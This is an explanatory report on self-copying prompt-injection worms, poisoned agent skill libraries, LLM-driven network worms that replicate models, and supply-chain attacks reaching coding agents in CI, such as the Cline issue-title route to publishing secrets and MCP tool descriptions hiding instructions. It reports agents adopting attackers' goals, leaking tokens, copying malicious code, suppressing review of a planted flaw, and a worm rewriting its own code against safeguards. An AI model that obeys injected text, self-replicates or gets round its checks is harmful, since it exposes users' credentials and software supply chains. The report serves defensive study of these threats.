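| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 90–100% |

R fell over time because fewer uninfected assistants were left. The early figures are based on only 19 to 30 infections per model, so a single assistant can change them a lot. One Kimi-K2.6 assistant infected 19 others, and without it that model's early R would be about 1.4.

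Across all the runs, the most prolific 20% of infected assistants caused 69% of the infections, while 53% infected nobody. The three assistants that spread the worm most also had the most people reading their files. In one run, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps. With GPT-5.6 Luna, however, no assistant infected more than three others.

Clearing an assistant's memory does not end such an outbreak, because the infected files still circulate. In one run, an assistant read one of the three starting files without becoming infected. Three other assistants later read the same file. They and the assistants downstream of them accounted for 25 of the run's 28 infections.

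In smaller simulations with 3 to 12 people, the researchers measured exposure to infected files separately from infection after exposure. When a clean assistant read a file, the file was infected between 18% and 55% of the time, depending on the model. After reading an infected file, the assistant adopted the attacker's goal between 69% and 100% of the time. Exposure was therefore the main limit on spread, and *AgentWorm* had to assume that exposure.

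The measured contacts are still artificial, because the researchers arranged the 30-person communities so that most assistants were within three hops of a starting file and outbreaks would not die out. An early R above 1 therefore does not show that R would be above 1 in a real office. The comparison between models is more reliable, because the researchers tested all four with the same people, tasks and starting points.

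Every assistant in a run also used the same model, and the researchers had tuned the attack to that model. Finding a working attack took 109 test runs and less than $2 in model calls for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 4,002 runs and about $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. At that point, about a fifth of its test runs reached a second hop. They expect a longer search would have succeeded, but this is a guess based largely on how the search for GPT-5.6 Luna went.

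### Why the main attack needs a server

All the results in the table come from an attack that uses the attacker's own server. Without that server, a model might shorten the instructions each time it saves them to memory or writes them to the next file, until too little is left to infect another agent.

The server repairs this damage. The infected assistant's memory holds the attacker's goal, a short instruction to pass it on, and a command for uploading files. When Maya asks for a handover note, the assistant writes one and sends it to the server, which adds a complete copy of the attack and returns the file. The assistant then saves the file for Maya to share.

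The researchers argue that the assistant still does the copying, because its drafts contained the goal and the upload command before it contacted the server. Their records support this, but the measured infection rates depend on the repairs, so they do not show how well an assistant could copy the whole attack by itself.

The attacker also gets copies of the files through the server, and between 96% and 100% of infected assistants uploaded at least one. But the attacker has to keep the server running, and a company can interrupt the attack by letting assistants contact only approved addresses. By default, OpenClaw lets assistants fetch pages from any public address.

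The researchers also tested a prompt-only version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running 30 of the smaller simulations twice each. This version fully infected 21% of assistants, meaning they remembered both the goal and how to pass it on. The server version fully infected 32% to 73%, depending on the model.

| Hop | Prompt-only runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 5% |

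The server probably accounts for part of the difference, but the comparison is not a fair test of it because the prompt-only version ran on a different model and its developers searched much less for a good wording. None of the changes they tried improved on their starting version. The type of work also mattered. Half of the runs about healthcare operations reached a second hop, compared with a tenth of those about personal productivity, probably because healthcare staff exchange more structured briefings.

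Checking what an assistant saves could stop either version. In the researchers' test, a general-purpose classifier correctly sorted 104 infected memory files and 104 clean ones, but at first it also flagged all 24 files containing harmless instructions, such as a user's own rules. When the researchers asked it whether the instructions seemed to come from someone other than the user, it flagged only four of those 24 and still caught every infected file from the main attack.

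### Files that agents read on a schedule

Some agents run at set intervals and read a list of pending tasks. A worm saved in that list can execute without anyone starting a session or opening a file. In May, Zha and Wang (2026) tested this on three agent programs in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*. They did not name the programs because the developers were still working on fixes.

After one initial message, the worm completed three-hop chains in each program without further human action. It also completed a three-hop chain across programs whose agents shared a messaging channel. Using several kinds of agent may therefore be no safer for a company than using one.

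The schedule sets the generation interval, so the worm can keep spreading at the same pace overnight. Zha and Wang conclude that a worm could reach every connected agent within minutes if the intervals were short, but this would also require nearly every message to infect its readers. They report 100% success with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they don't say how many trials they ran, and both models are old. Their results show that such chains are possible but don't establish how often they would happen.

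In further tests, an infected agent without permission to send messages kept the worm but could not spread it. An agent without permission to write files could not keep the worm but could still pass it on. Preventing saved changes, as OpenClaw's sandbox does, may therefore not stop a prompt that spreads within a single session.

Their proposed defence tracks where text came from. If outside text has influenced a file, the agent cannot load that file while it is able to take risky actions, such as sending messages or changing its own settings. The defence blocked all their attacks on the one program they tested it on. They also prove that it prevents this kind of worm, provided the system treats everything a model writes after reading outside text as untrusted.

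That condition could interfere with ordinary work, because if Maya's agent reads an email and then writes a note about it, the note becomes untrusted too. Zha and Wang report that ordinary work continued normally, but they do not publish measurements of any disruption.

### Where the second hop failed

A saved instruction can keep copying itself inside one agent without spreading to others. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that write small tools, called skills, and save them for later tasks. Before writing a new skill, the agent looks at similar ones in its library and may copy parts of them.

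The researchers added eight malicious skills to a library of 232 harmless ones. The malicious skills contained code for stealing secrets and comments claiming the code was required. Across 153 programming tasks, six models copied the malicious code into a new skill 20% to 42% of the time. Even without the misleading comments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 11% of tasks by imitating what it had read.

Wu and colleagues then removed the original eight skills and ran five more rounds, replacing half of the library with newly written skills each time. The infection continued with three of the six models. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, 68% of tasks in the last round still produced a malicious skill. The infection could survive the deletion of the attacker's files because the agent had written its own copies under new names.

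They describe this growth with a formula much like R:

ρ = c × q × φ,

where c is the chance that the agent copies an infected skill it has retrieved, q is how often later tasks retrieve that skill in each round, and φ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied malicious code more readily than Gemma 4, yet its infection died out while Gemma 4's continued. DeepSeek's skills were so specialised that later tasks rarely retrieved them. The formula had predicted that DeepSeek's infection would continue, because it did not allow for copies competing with one another to be retrieved.

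All of this happened within one agent's library. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that the same researchers also tried to spread the infection between agents through social media posts, but it never reached a second hop. A library shared by many agents might spread the code further, since the agents would not need to exchange posts.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which studied ideas that agents pass on by persuading each other, also found that the second hop was difficult. One of six coding agents started with instructions to promote a cause, such as protecting whales, and the researchers checked whether the others wrote it into their memory files. The idea spread fairly well when the first agent could message all the others, but much less when that agent could message only one, which then had to persuade the rest.

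A short warning about such ideas made the agents almost immune. Wu and colleagues' four-line warning against copying supposedly required code was similarly effective, keeping the share of infected tasks at or below 6.7%. The strictest warning in *AgentWorm* was much less effective, possibly because the agents faced repeated attempts and stored the warning alongside the worm. A warning that works against one attack may therefore give little protection against another.

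### Loss of wording over successive hops

A self-copying prompt often loses part of its wording each time a model copies it. In *AgentWorm*, an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a colleague after several hops, which gave the next agent less reason to obey it. Prompts stored in web pages and skill packages avoided this problem because each agent received the same file.

| Route | Success per hop | Chains that would survive five hops at that rate |
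|---|---|---|
| Text in chat | 74% | 22% |
| Web page | 86% | 47% |
| Skill package | 96% | 82% |

A constant loss of this kind lowers R but may not stop an outbreak. If each infected agent would infect three others with perfect copies, but only 74% of copies work, R is still 2.2. Loss that accumulates over generations slows the spread more. If R starts at 3 and each generation's copies are 74% as infectious as the last, R falls to 2.2, 1.6, 1.2 and then 0.9, so new infections begin to decline after the fourth generation, even if nobody has noticed the worm.

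In the prompt-only test in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, most of the loss came from assistants leaving the attack out altogether rather than rewording it. Assistants that remembered the attack omitted it from 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. When they did include it, the instruction to pass it on was unchanged, word for word, in 72% to 80% of files. The figures for the later hops are uncertain because only 14 infected files came from the second hop and five from the third.

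Attackers can counter this decay. *AgentWorm*'s infected agents asked each new victim to paste back the saved text, compared it with the original and corrected any differences. Even with this check, only 74% of hops succeeded. Zha and Wang used language models to search for wording that keeps its effect when an agent summarises or paraphrases it. They report that the wording they found survived better than ordinary wording but do not say by how much.

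The most reliable methods store the exact text outside the agents, so a skill marketplace can delete the package that contains it, or a company can block the web page or server that hosts it. This would stop new infections by that route, but agents that had already saved the worm's instructions would keep them until someone deleted them from the agents' files.

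## Worms that use a language model to choose their attacks

A third kind of worm uses a language model to choose how to break into each new machine. It either carries the model with it or queries one hosted elsewhere. Unlike Shai-Hulud, it doesn't need someone to install an infected package, and unlike a self-copying prompt, it doesn't need someone else's model to follow its instructions. Researchers have built such worms in test networks, and there seem to be no confirmed outbreaks outside them.

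In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks that separately test the skills a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computers and installing itself on them. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat, but already had many of the skills and were improving rapidly. Two studies from May and June 2026 combined these skills.

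### What the model adds

Most worms carry a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017, relied on a flaw its makers had chosen in advance. A patch had been available for months, and the worm could not use the flaw on patched machines.

Suppose an office has an unpatched file server and a security camera that still uses its factory password. A worm written for the server's flaw can't attack the camera, but one that uses a language model can examine each device, guess at a weakness, and try something else if the first guess fails. It could still get in through the camera after the office patches the server.

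The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* chooses its attacks with an open-weight language model, which anyone can download and run. The model fits on a single data-centre GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large language models. Because the worm doesn't rely on a commercial model, no provider can cut off its access by closing an account.

The results show what a fairly small model can do with the help of careful human engineering. A surrounding program divides each attack into stages, records what has already failed and gives the model only the information it needs for the current stage. The model often made mistakes when installing software, so the researchers wrote tools that do most of the copying and left the model to deal with problems.

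### Seven days in a network of 33 machines

The researchers released the worm 15 times in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, such as outdated software or a bad setting. Each time, the worm ran for seven days without human help.

On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and started a working copy of itself on 20.4 (62%). The longest chain of copies in each run averaged 5.1 generations, and two runs reached seven. The paper gives the share of the network where the worm gained administrator access as 73.8%, but that figure seems to be a share of the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm correctly identified in an average run.

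The model identified the planted weakness in 82% of attempts, but the worm gained administrator access in only 44%. The most common reason for failure was that the model had the right idea but wrote faulty code. Once the worm had access, it copied itself 88% of the time, so an attempt had roughly a 39% chance of producing a new copy. More than a third of the machines were still uninfected after a week, probably because some were much harder to enter than others. If every attempt had the same chance, five attempts would infect a machine 91% of the time.

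The researchers also added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given published information about the flaws, the worm gained administrator access in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, that information included instructions for exploiting them, and the worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. This is good evidence that a model can act on new instructions, but weaker evidence that it can work out an attack from a warning alone. Even if it can't, companies that take weeks to install patches would be exposed, because attackers often publish such instructions soon after a flaw becomes known.

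Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. This showed the researchers that they could not trust any safeguard inside the virtual machines, so they enforced the isolation from outside.

### Copying the model to the next machine

In these runs, the worm's language model ran on a shared pool of GPUs because the researchers had too few to give each simulated company its own. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in setting up the model on a victim's GPU in 22 of 32 attempts.

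In every test in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a model had to break into a web server, find its login details, and install a language model there along with the software that lets it act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the installed model answered requests.

| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
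|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
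| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The number in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters, or weights, which are the values a model learns in training. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own systems, so Claude and GPT could not copy themselves, and the 81% for Opus 4.6 measures how well it can install another developer's model.

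The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months almost entirely because Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4 at installing the copied model. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but got the copied model working in only two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and got the model working in 29. The servers were so easy to break into that the test could hardly show whether the newer model was better at hacking.

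Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 at 33%, but the Qwen models handed the copying to a second agent, while GPT-5.4 did the whole job in one session. Qwen3.5-122B failed most often at that handover.

Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs, but Air and colleagues could sometimes avoid this by presenting it as a hacking competition or a safety test. An attacker can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so the rate in runs without refusals better indicates what a determined attacker could do.

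A worm has to repeat its success from each new machine. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time on the first hop, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, with each later hop starting from a saved copy of a successful one. With a single attempt at each hop, only about one chain in a thousand would complete all three:

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001.

A real worm could try again after a failure. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India without human help. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers describe only one such chain, which is too few to estimate a success rate.

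### Computing power and model size

A model of this kind needs a GPU with a lot of memory, which most machines do not have. Only five of the 33 machines in the simulated company counted as GPU machines. Infected machines without a GPU sent their model queries to machines that had one. The researchers write that defenders could not stop the worm by disabling any subset of the infected machines. This seems too strong, because if defenders disabled every machine running the model, the remaining copies of the worm would have no model to plan their attacks with.

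Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable GPUs and that current open-weight models can break into. Few servers on the public internet have such GPUs, although the number is growing.

The size of the model is another obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 GB, roughly 40,000 times as much as the 3 MB file that contained the first Shai-Hulud. Sending the model over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than two and a half hours. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts say that transfers this large would probably look suspicious on a monitored company network. They would stand out less at a company that works with AI, where people routinely move large models.

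A worm could avoid the transfer by using a model already on the victim's machine. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, describes a prototype by the security company Dreadnode that does this. It would work only on machines with a capable enough model installed.

Attackers could also use smaller models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this at Anthropic on cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

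The devices were slow. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that 15 TV boxes working together ran a 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. According to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), Anthropic estimated that preparing new devices would take 28 to 51 hours with the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours with the larger one.

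A bigger model, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight devices in a simulated network in four of five trials. According to Saxton, the researchers call the results an upper bound because the devices accepted commands without a password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that the tests did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. The objection is valid but limited in scope. In the hardware tests, too, the model installed a different model, Llama 3.1-8B, rather than a copy of itself.

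Zhou and Freeman do not claim to have built a complete worm. They found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. Even then, the number of infected devices might take days to double.

### Speed compared with a package worm

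A package worm can copy itself by repeating the same steps for each package, without having to plan each attack. Shai-Hulud 2.0 did this at Postman, going from an infected build to 51 malicious releases in about fifteen minutes.

The worm in the simulated company needed hundreds of answers from its model for each target and took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines. It might have taken longer without the shared GPUs, because only one machine would have been able to run the model at first. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy, but they gave the model the address of a single easy target, while the worm in the simulated company had to find its targets and move on when an attack failed.

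The number of infected machines in the simulated company also grew at a fairly steady rate at first, instead of accelerating as an outbreak with R above 1 normally does. This may be because the worm infected the easiest machines first, leaving harder targets for later copies.

A package worm is also delayed, because it spreads only when someone installs the infected release. If Maya publishes a package that other maintainers install only twice a month, the worm could take weeks to reach one of them. A worm that uses a language model can start attacking its next target immediately, so it depends less on its victims' habits, though its attacks take longer.

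Slow spread gives defenders more time only if they are monitoring the network. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At the pace measured in the simulated company, the worm would have reached half the network by the fifth day. However, that worm did not try to hide, and monitoring software could look for the consistent traces it left, such as reuse of the same passwords across machines.

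Cleanup could also take longer than with a package worm, because the infected machines belong to many owners and no single organisation can remove the worm from all of them. The worm can also reinfect a cleaned machine if the original weakness is still there.

### What the test networks lacked

The 33 machines had no antivirus software, no active firewall and no security team to disconnect infected ones. Each machine could reach all the others, and each had a weakness. The researchers chose these conditions to test how well the model could plan and adapt, so the 62% infection rate is not a forecast for a real company.

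Dividing a network into separate parts could greatly limit a worm's spread. Suppose Maya's company lets each machine connect to only four others, and one machine in ten has a weakness that the worm can exploit. An infected machine can then reach an average of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 vulnerable machines, so R cannot exceed 0.4, no matter how capable the model is or how often the worm attempts an attack.

The servers that Air and colleagues used were also easier to attack than most real ones. Each had a single simple flaw and stored the login details for the whole machine where the web application could reach them, which real applications rarely do. The servers had none of the usual protections, such as limits on repeated requests or software that detects intruders.

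Other choices may have made the worms weaker than an attacker's version. Neither study retrained its models for the task, and the 33-machine study deliberately left out features that would have made its worm harder to detect or remove.

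## Coding agents within reach of publishing credentials

A worm can use a language model the victim already runs instead of carrying its own. Coding agents read text from strangers, and some can also reach publishing credentials. An agent on a developer's laptop can often read the same files as the developer, including the one that holds the publish token. An agent in CI may share a cache with the job that releases the developer's packages.

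### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a CI job in which Anthropic's Claude answered new GitHub issues, the public posts where people report bugs. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue. The job copied the issue's title into Claude's instructions and let Claude run shell commands. Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, describes how a stranger could get from an issue title to Cline's publishing secrets:

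1. The title poses as an error message and tells Claude to install a helper package. The package's address seems to belong to Cline's repository, but the code comes from a stranger's fork.
2. Claude runs the install, which starts the package's install script before Claude can inspect it.
3. The script fills the repository's cache with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub deletes older entries to make room, and the script puts altered files in their place.
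4. The job that publishes a test version of Cline every night loads the altered files, and these send its publishing secrets to the attacker.

The issue job had no publishing secrets of its own, so the attacker had to go through the cache, as the TanStack attacker did three months later.

Anyone with the nightly job's secrets could also publish Cline's normal releases, because two marketplaces for editor extensions gave each publisher a single identity for all its extensions, and on npm the test and normal versions were the same package.

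Khan tested only the first part of this route. In a copy of Cline's repository, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt. He worked out the rest from Cline's workflow files and from his experience with Cacheract, a tool he had written to poison caches.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, followed up three times without a useful answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Cline also tried to replace its publishing tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. The next day someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old tokens.

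One of the publishing credentials still worked, and at 11:26 UTC on 17 February someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only significant change was a post-install script that installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent that researchers later used to test AgentWorm. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release at 11:40, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 and deprecated the bad one at 19:30, almost eight hours after StepSecurity flagged it.

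StepSecurity estimated that the unauthorised version was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline CLI normally had about 90,000 downloads a week, or 4,300 in eight hours, so most people who downloaded it during that time probably got the unauthorised version.

The release did little harm. Cline says the release delivered no malicious code and that its editor extensions were never affected. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, classifies the release as malicious code. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as malicious, since OpenClaw is legitimate software but the script installed it without users' permission.

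The token was probably stolen through the route Khan described, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got it. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way typical of Cacheract, so someone had probably poisoned the cache. Khan could not tell whether that person had got in through the issue job, though he considered it the most obvious way.

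The Cline release was not a worm because it never searched its victims' machines for publish tokens or used them to copy itself into other packages. With Shai-Hulud's code, it would have had an R above 1 if more than one download in 4,000 had yielded a new publisher's token.

### From a stranger's text to a project's credentials

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) has since tested how often text alone can start such an attack. It ran eleven attacks on AI review and issue-handling jobs built on tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. It ran the real jobs in temporary GitHub repositories, so the results come from a test environment but depend on GitHub's actual rules. At least one serious attack worked against every provider's tool.

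The attacks placed instructions either in an issue or pull request description, or in a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` that a pull request added. Projects keep standing instructions for agents in these files. The CI job fetches the proposed files before the review starts, and the agent's software loads the attacker's file as if the project's owner had written it.

| Model | Successful attacks through an issue or description | Successful attacks through an instruction file |
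|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Most models ignored instructions in an issue or description but followed the same kind of instruction in a file. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack only five times, however, so even five failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 43%. Khan's issue title worked every time on Claude Opus 4.5, perhaps because installing a missing tool looks like a normal part of the job.

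One group of attacks stole credentials. The standard tool for fetching code in CI had saved the job's GitHub token in a settings file, and the injected instructions made the agent post the token in a public comment. Three older benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools had no such file, so they could not reproduce this theft. The best of them wrongly predicted failure for 10 of the 14 attack variants that worked on GitHub.

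The stolen credentials were GitHub tokens and a key for Google's AI service. Neither allows publishing to npm, so the attacker would need another step, such as exploiting Cline's shared cache.

In the other group of file attacks, which stole nothing, the researchers proposed a security module with a deliberate flaw and added an instruction file saying that another team reviewed such code. Claude did not object to the flaw in its review, although it had pointed it out when the file was absent. If Maya trusts such a review and merges the change, her own release job will publish the flaw with valid provenance.

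In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) scanned 13,392 public workflows that use AI and judged 496 of them (3.7%) to be exploitable by a stranger. In 86.5% of these, the stranger's text could enter through an issue's title or body, as it did at Cline.

Only 103 of the 496 workflows passed the text to an agent that could act on it directly. In most of the others, a model wrote an answer and an ordinary script then used it unsafely. Wang and colleagues read the workflows without attacking them, and they did not count how many led to publishing credentials. The share that could end in an infected package is therefore unknown, but probably well below 3.7%.

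### Hidden text on GitHub

Real attacks of this kind appear to be rare. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for text that GitHub does not display but an agent still receives. They found 2,281 such passages addressed to AI.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Passages | Share |
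|---|---|---|
| A project coordinating its own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting or identifying other people's agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attack | 43 | 2% |

A project might use hidden text to stop two of its agents from working on the same issue. An agent posts a hidden claim, waits a few seconds and checks whether another agent claimed the issue first. Between June and September 2026, such messages became five times as common relative to the number of new issues and pull requests.

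In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden messages that recorded an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could post an identical message, and an agent that did not check who posted it might accept it. The researchers did not test whether the agents check this, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real messages.

The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted an agent that the project itself ran. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, and the rest were attempts to make an agent do an unrelated job or give a false verdict. Nakibly and Babo do not list self-copying among the attackers' goals.

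The count misses attacks like the one Khan described, because an issue title is visible. It may also include security researchers' tests of a project's defences. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use for such tests, though a thief could use them too.

To see whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 on five models with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, followed 8 of them at least in part. In one case it contacted the attacker's address and printed some of the job's settings. GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude 5.5 models followed none. But Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, so it would not have done its normal work on them either.

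Each model got only one try at each attack. The result still matters for projects that choose a small model to handle every new issue cheaply.

### What agents install and run

Bloom Security, the company that found the SlugFest flaw, measured how many packages agents install at dozens of large organisations. Agents now install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer, and the figure can approach 350 on a developer's machine (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

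These are a security vendor's own figures, published in a contributed article, and they do not fit together well. Adebayo also writes that there are two or three direct installs a day on a developer's machine, or 60 to 90 a month. The higher figure makes sense only if each of a developer's five or so agents installs that many, for a total of 300 to 450.

Bloom's figures also lack a comparison with people. If Maya's agent installs a package that she would otherwise have installed herself, the agent adds nothing to the worm's spread. If agents double total installs and nothing else changes, R doubles. No published measurement seems to show which case is closer to the truth.

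*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how carefully agents treat the code they run. The researchers hid malicious scripts in copies of 20 real repositories and asked OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, to do ordinary work in them. They counted an attack as successful if the script sent out a secret they had planted.

| Task | Runs in which the secret leaked |
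|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The agent was also less likely to warn the user when running tests than when installing the project. Zhu and colleagues think agents treat test files as tooling and do not inspect them. Telling the agent to follow security rules led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce the thefts, often because the warning came after the script had run. Running tests was also the riskiest task in smaller experiments with other agents and models, including Claude Code.

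This result does not show that agents are more careless than people, because no human developers took part. Many developers also run a project's tests without reading them first. For package worms, the result mainly means that developers can't rely on an agent to review code before running it. If an infected dependency runs during the tests for `tidy-dates`, Maya's agent may start those tests as readily as she would.

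An attacker can also adapt the malicious code to a particular agent. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojanForge, a program that does this automatically. It tracks which parts of a repository the agent runs during a task, chooses an inconspicuous place for the code and tries different disguises. If the agent notices the code, TrojanForge uses the agent's stated reasons to improve the next attempt.

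In tests, TrojanForge eventually succeeded in 72% of cases, ranging from 65% against Claude Code with Opus 4.8 to 75% against a DeepSeek agent. It needed about five to eight attempts per repository on average, depending on the attack's goal. A worm that publishes the same code everywhere cannot adjust to each victim this way, but its author could do the testing before the first release.

### Many projects with the same model

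If most projects use the same model, a single attack might work on most of them. Suppose each infected release reaches the agents of five other maintainers, and the attack works against only one model. If ten models are equally common, R is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and the outbreak ends, but if everyone uses the vulnerable model, R is 5 and it spreads.

Projects concentrate on a few products. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex and 1,600 for Google's Gemini. These are file counts, though, and one product can run several models. The same instruction-file attacks that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their tests failed on Claude Opus 4.7.

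The TrojanForge experiments separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, the software that gives the model its tools. Yang and colleagues took repositories that had fooled one agent and tried them on others. Changing the model while keeping the harness moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the harness moved it by at most 9. Two projects that use different agents but the same model may therefore have much the same weakness.

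Using different models gives only partial protection, because many attacks also worked on agents they were not built for:

| Goal of the malicious code | Success against the agent it was built for | Success when tried on a different agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steal data | 56% | 59% |
| Delete files | 55% | 63% |
| Change security-related values | 79% | 44% |
| Add a backdoor | 96% | 36% |

The last column covers only repositories that had already fooled one agent, so its values can be higher than those in the column before it. Code that steals data was hard to hide but transferred well once it worked, perhaps because it depends less on the details of each project. A worm needs this kind of code to steal publish tokens.

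A shared model can also help defenders. Attacks on Opus 4.8 had an average success rate of 28% to 29% in all four harnesses, while attacks on two of the other models averaged above 49% in every harness. If everyone used the most resistant model, attacks would succeed less often than with an even mixture of models, at least until someone found an attack that worked well on it. AgentWorm's success also depended heavily on the model.

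Projects can share a weakness even if they use different models. Of the 496 exploitable workflows that Wang and colleagues found, 79% used the same GitHub component, `ai-inference`. They list 26 cases in which maintainers responded. Seven of those workflows are named `summary.yml`, probably because people copied them from the same template.

### Malware that enlists agents

Some malware uses a coding agent after reaching a machine. In the s1ngularity attack of August 2025, install scripts in infected Nx packages started Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q if the developer had them installed. Snyk explains that the scripts turned off the agents' permission checks and used them to look for secrets. The attack stole credentials from real developers but did not use the agents to publish more packages.

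The security company Socket disclosed a worm called SANDWORM_MODE on 20 February 2026, after finding at least 19 infected npm packages. Their names imitated those of popular packages such as `claude-code` and `supports-color` (Raj, 2026, *SANDWORM_MODE*).

The first of the worm's two stages stole npm tokens, GitHub tokens and cryptocurrency keys, according to SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE*. The second stage normally began 48 to 96 hours later, which made it harder to connect with the original install.

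The worm could also add a malicious tool server to the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and other AI assistants. Such a server gives an assistant extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. CyberInsider reports that the tools were named for harmless tasks, such as scanning dependencies, but their descriptions contained prompt injections with instructions to collect passwords, cloud credentials and npm tokens without informing the user.

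Suppose Maya has installed one of the infected packages and later asks her assistant to check her project's dependencies. The assistant finds a tool that seems right for the job, reads its description, and may follow the hidden instructions to search for secrets. The search would then come from a program Maya uses every day.

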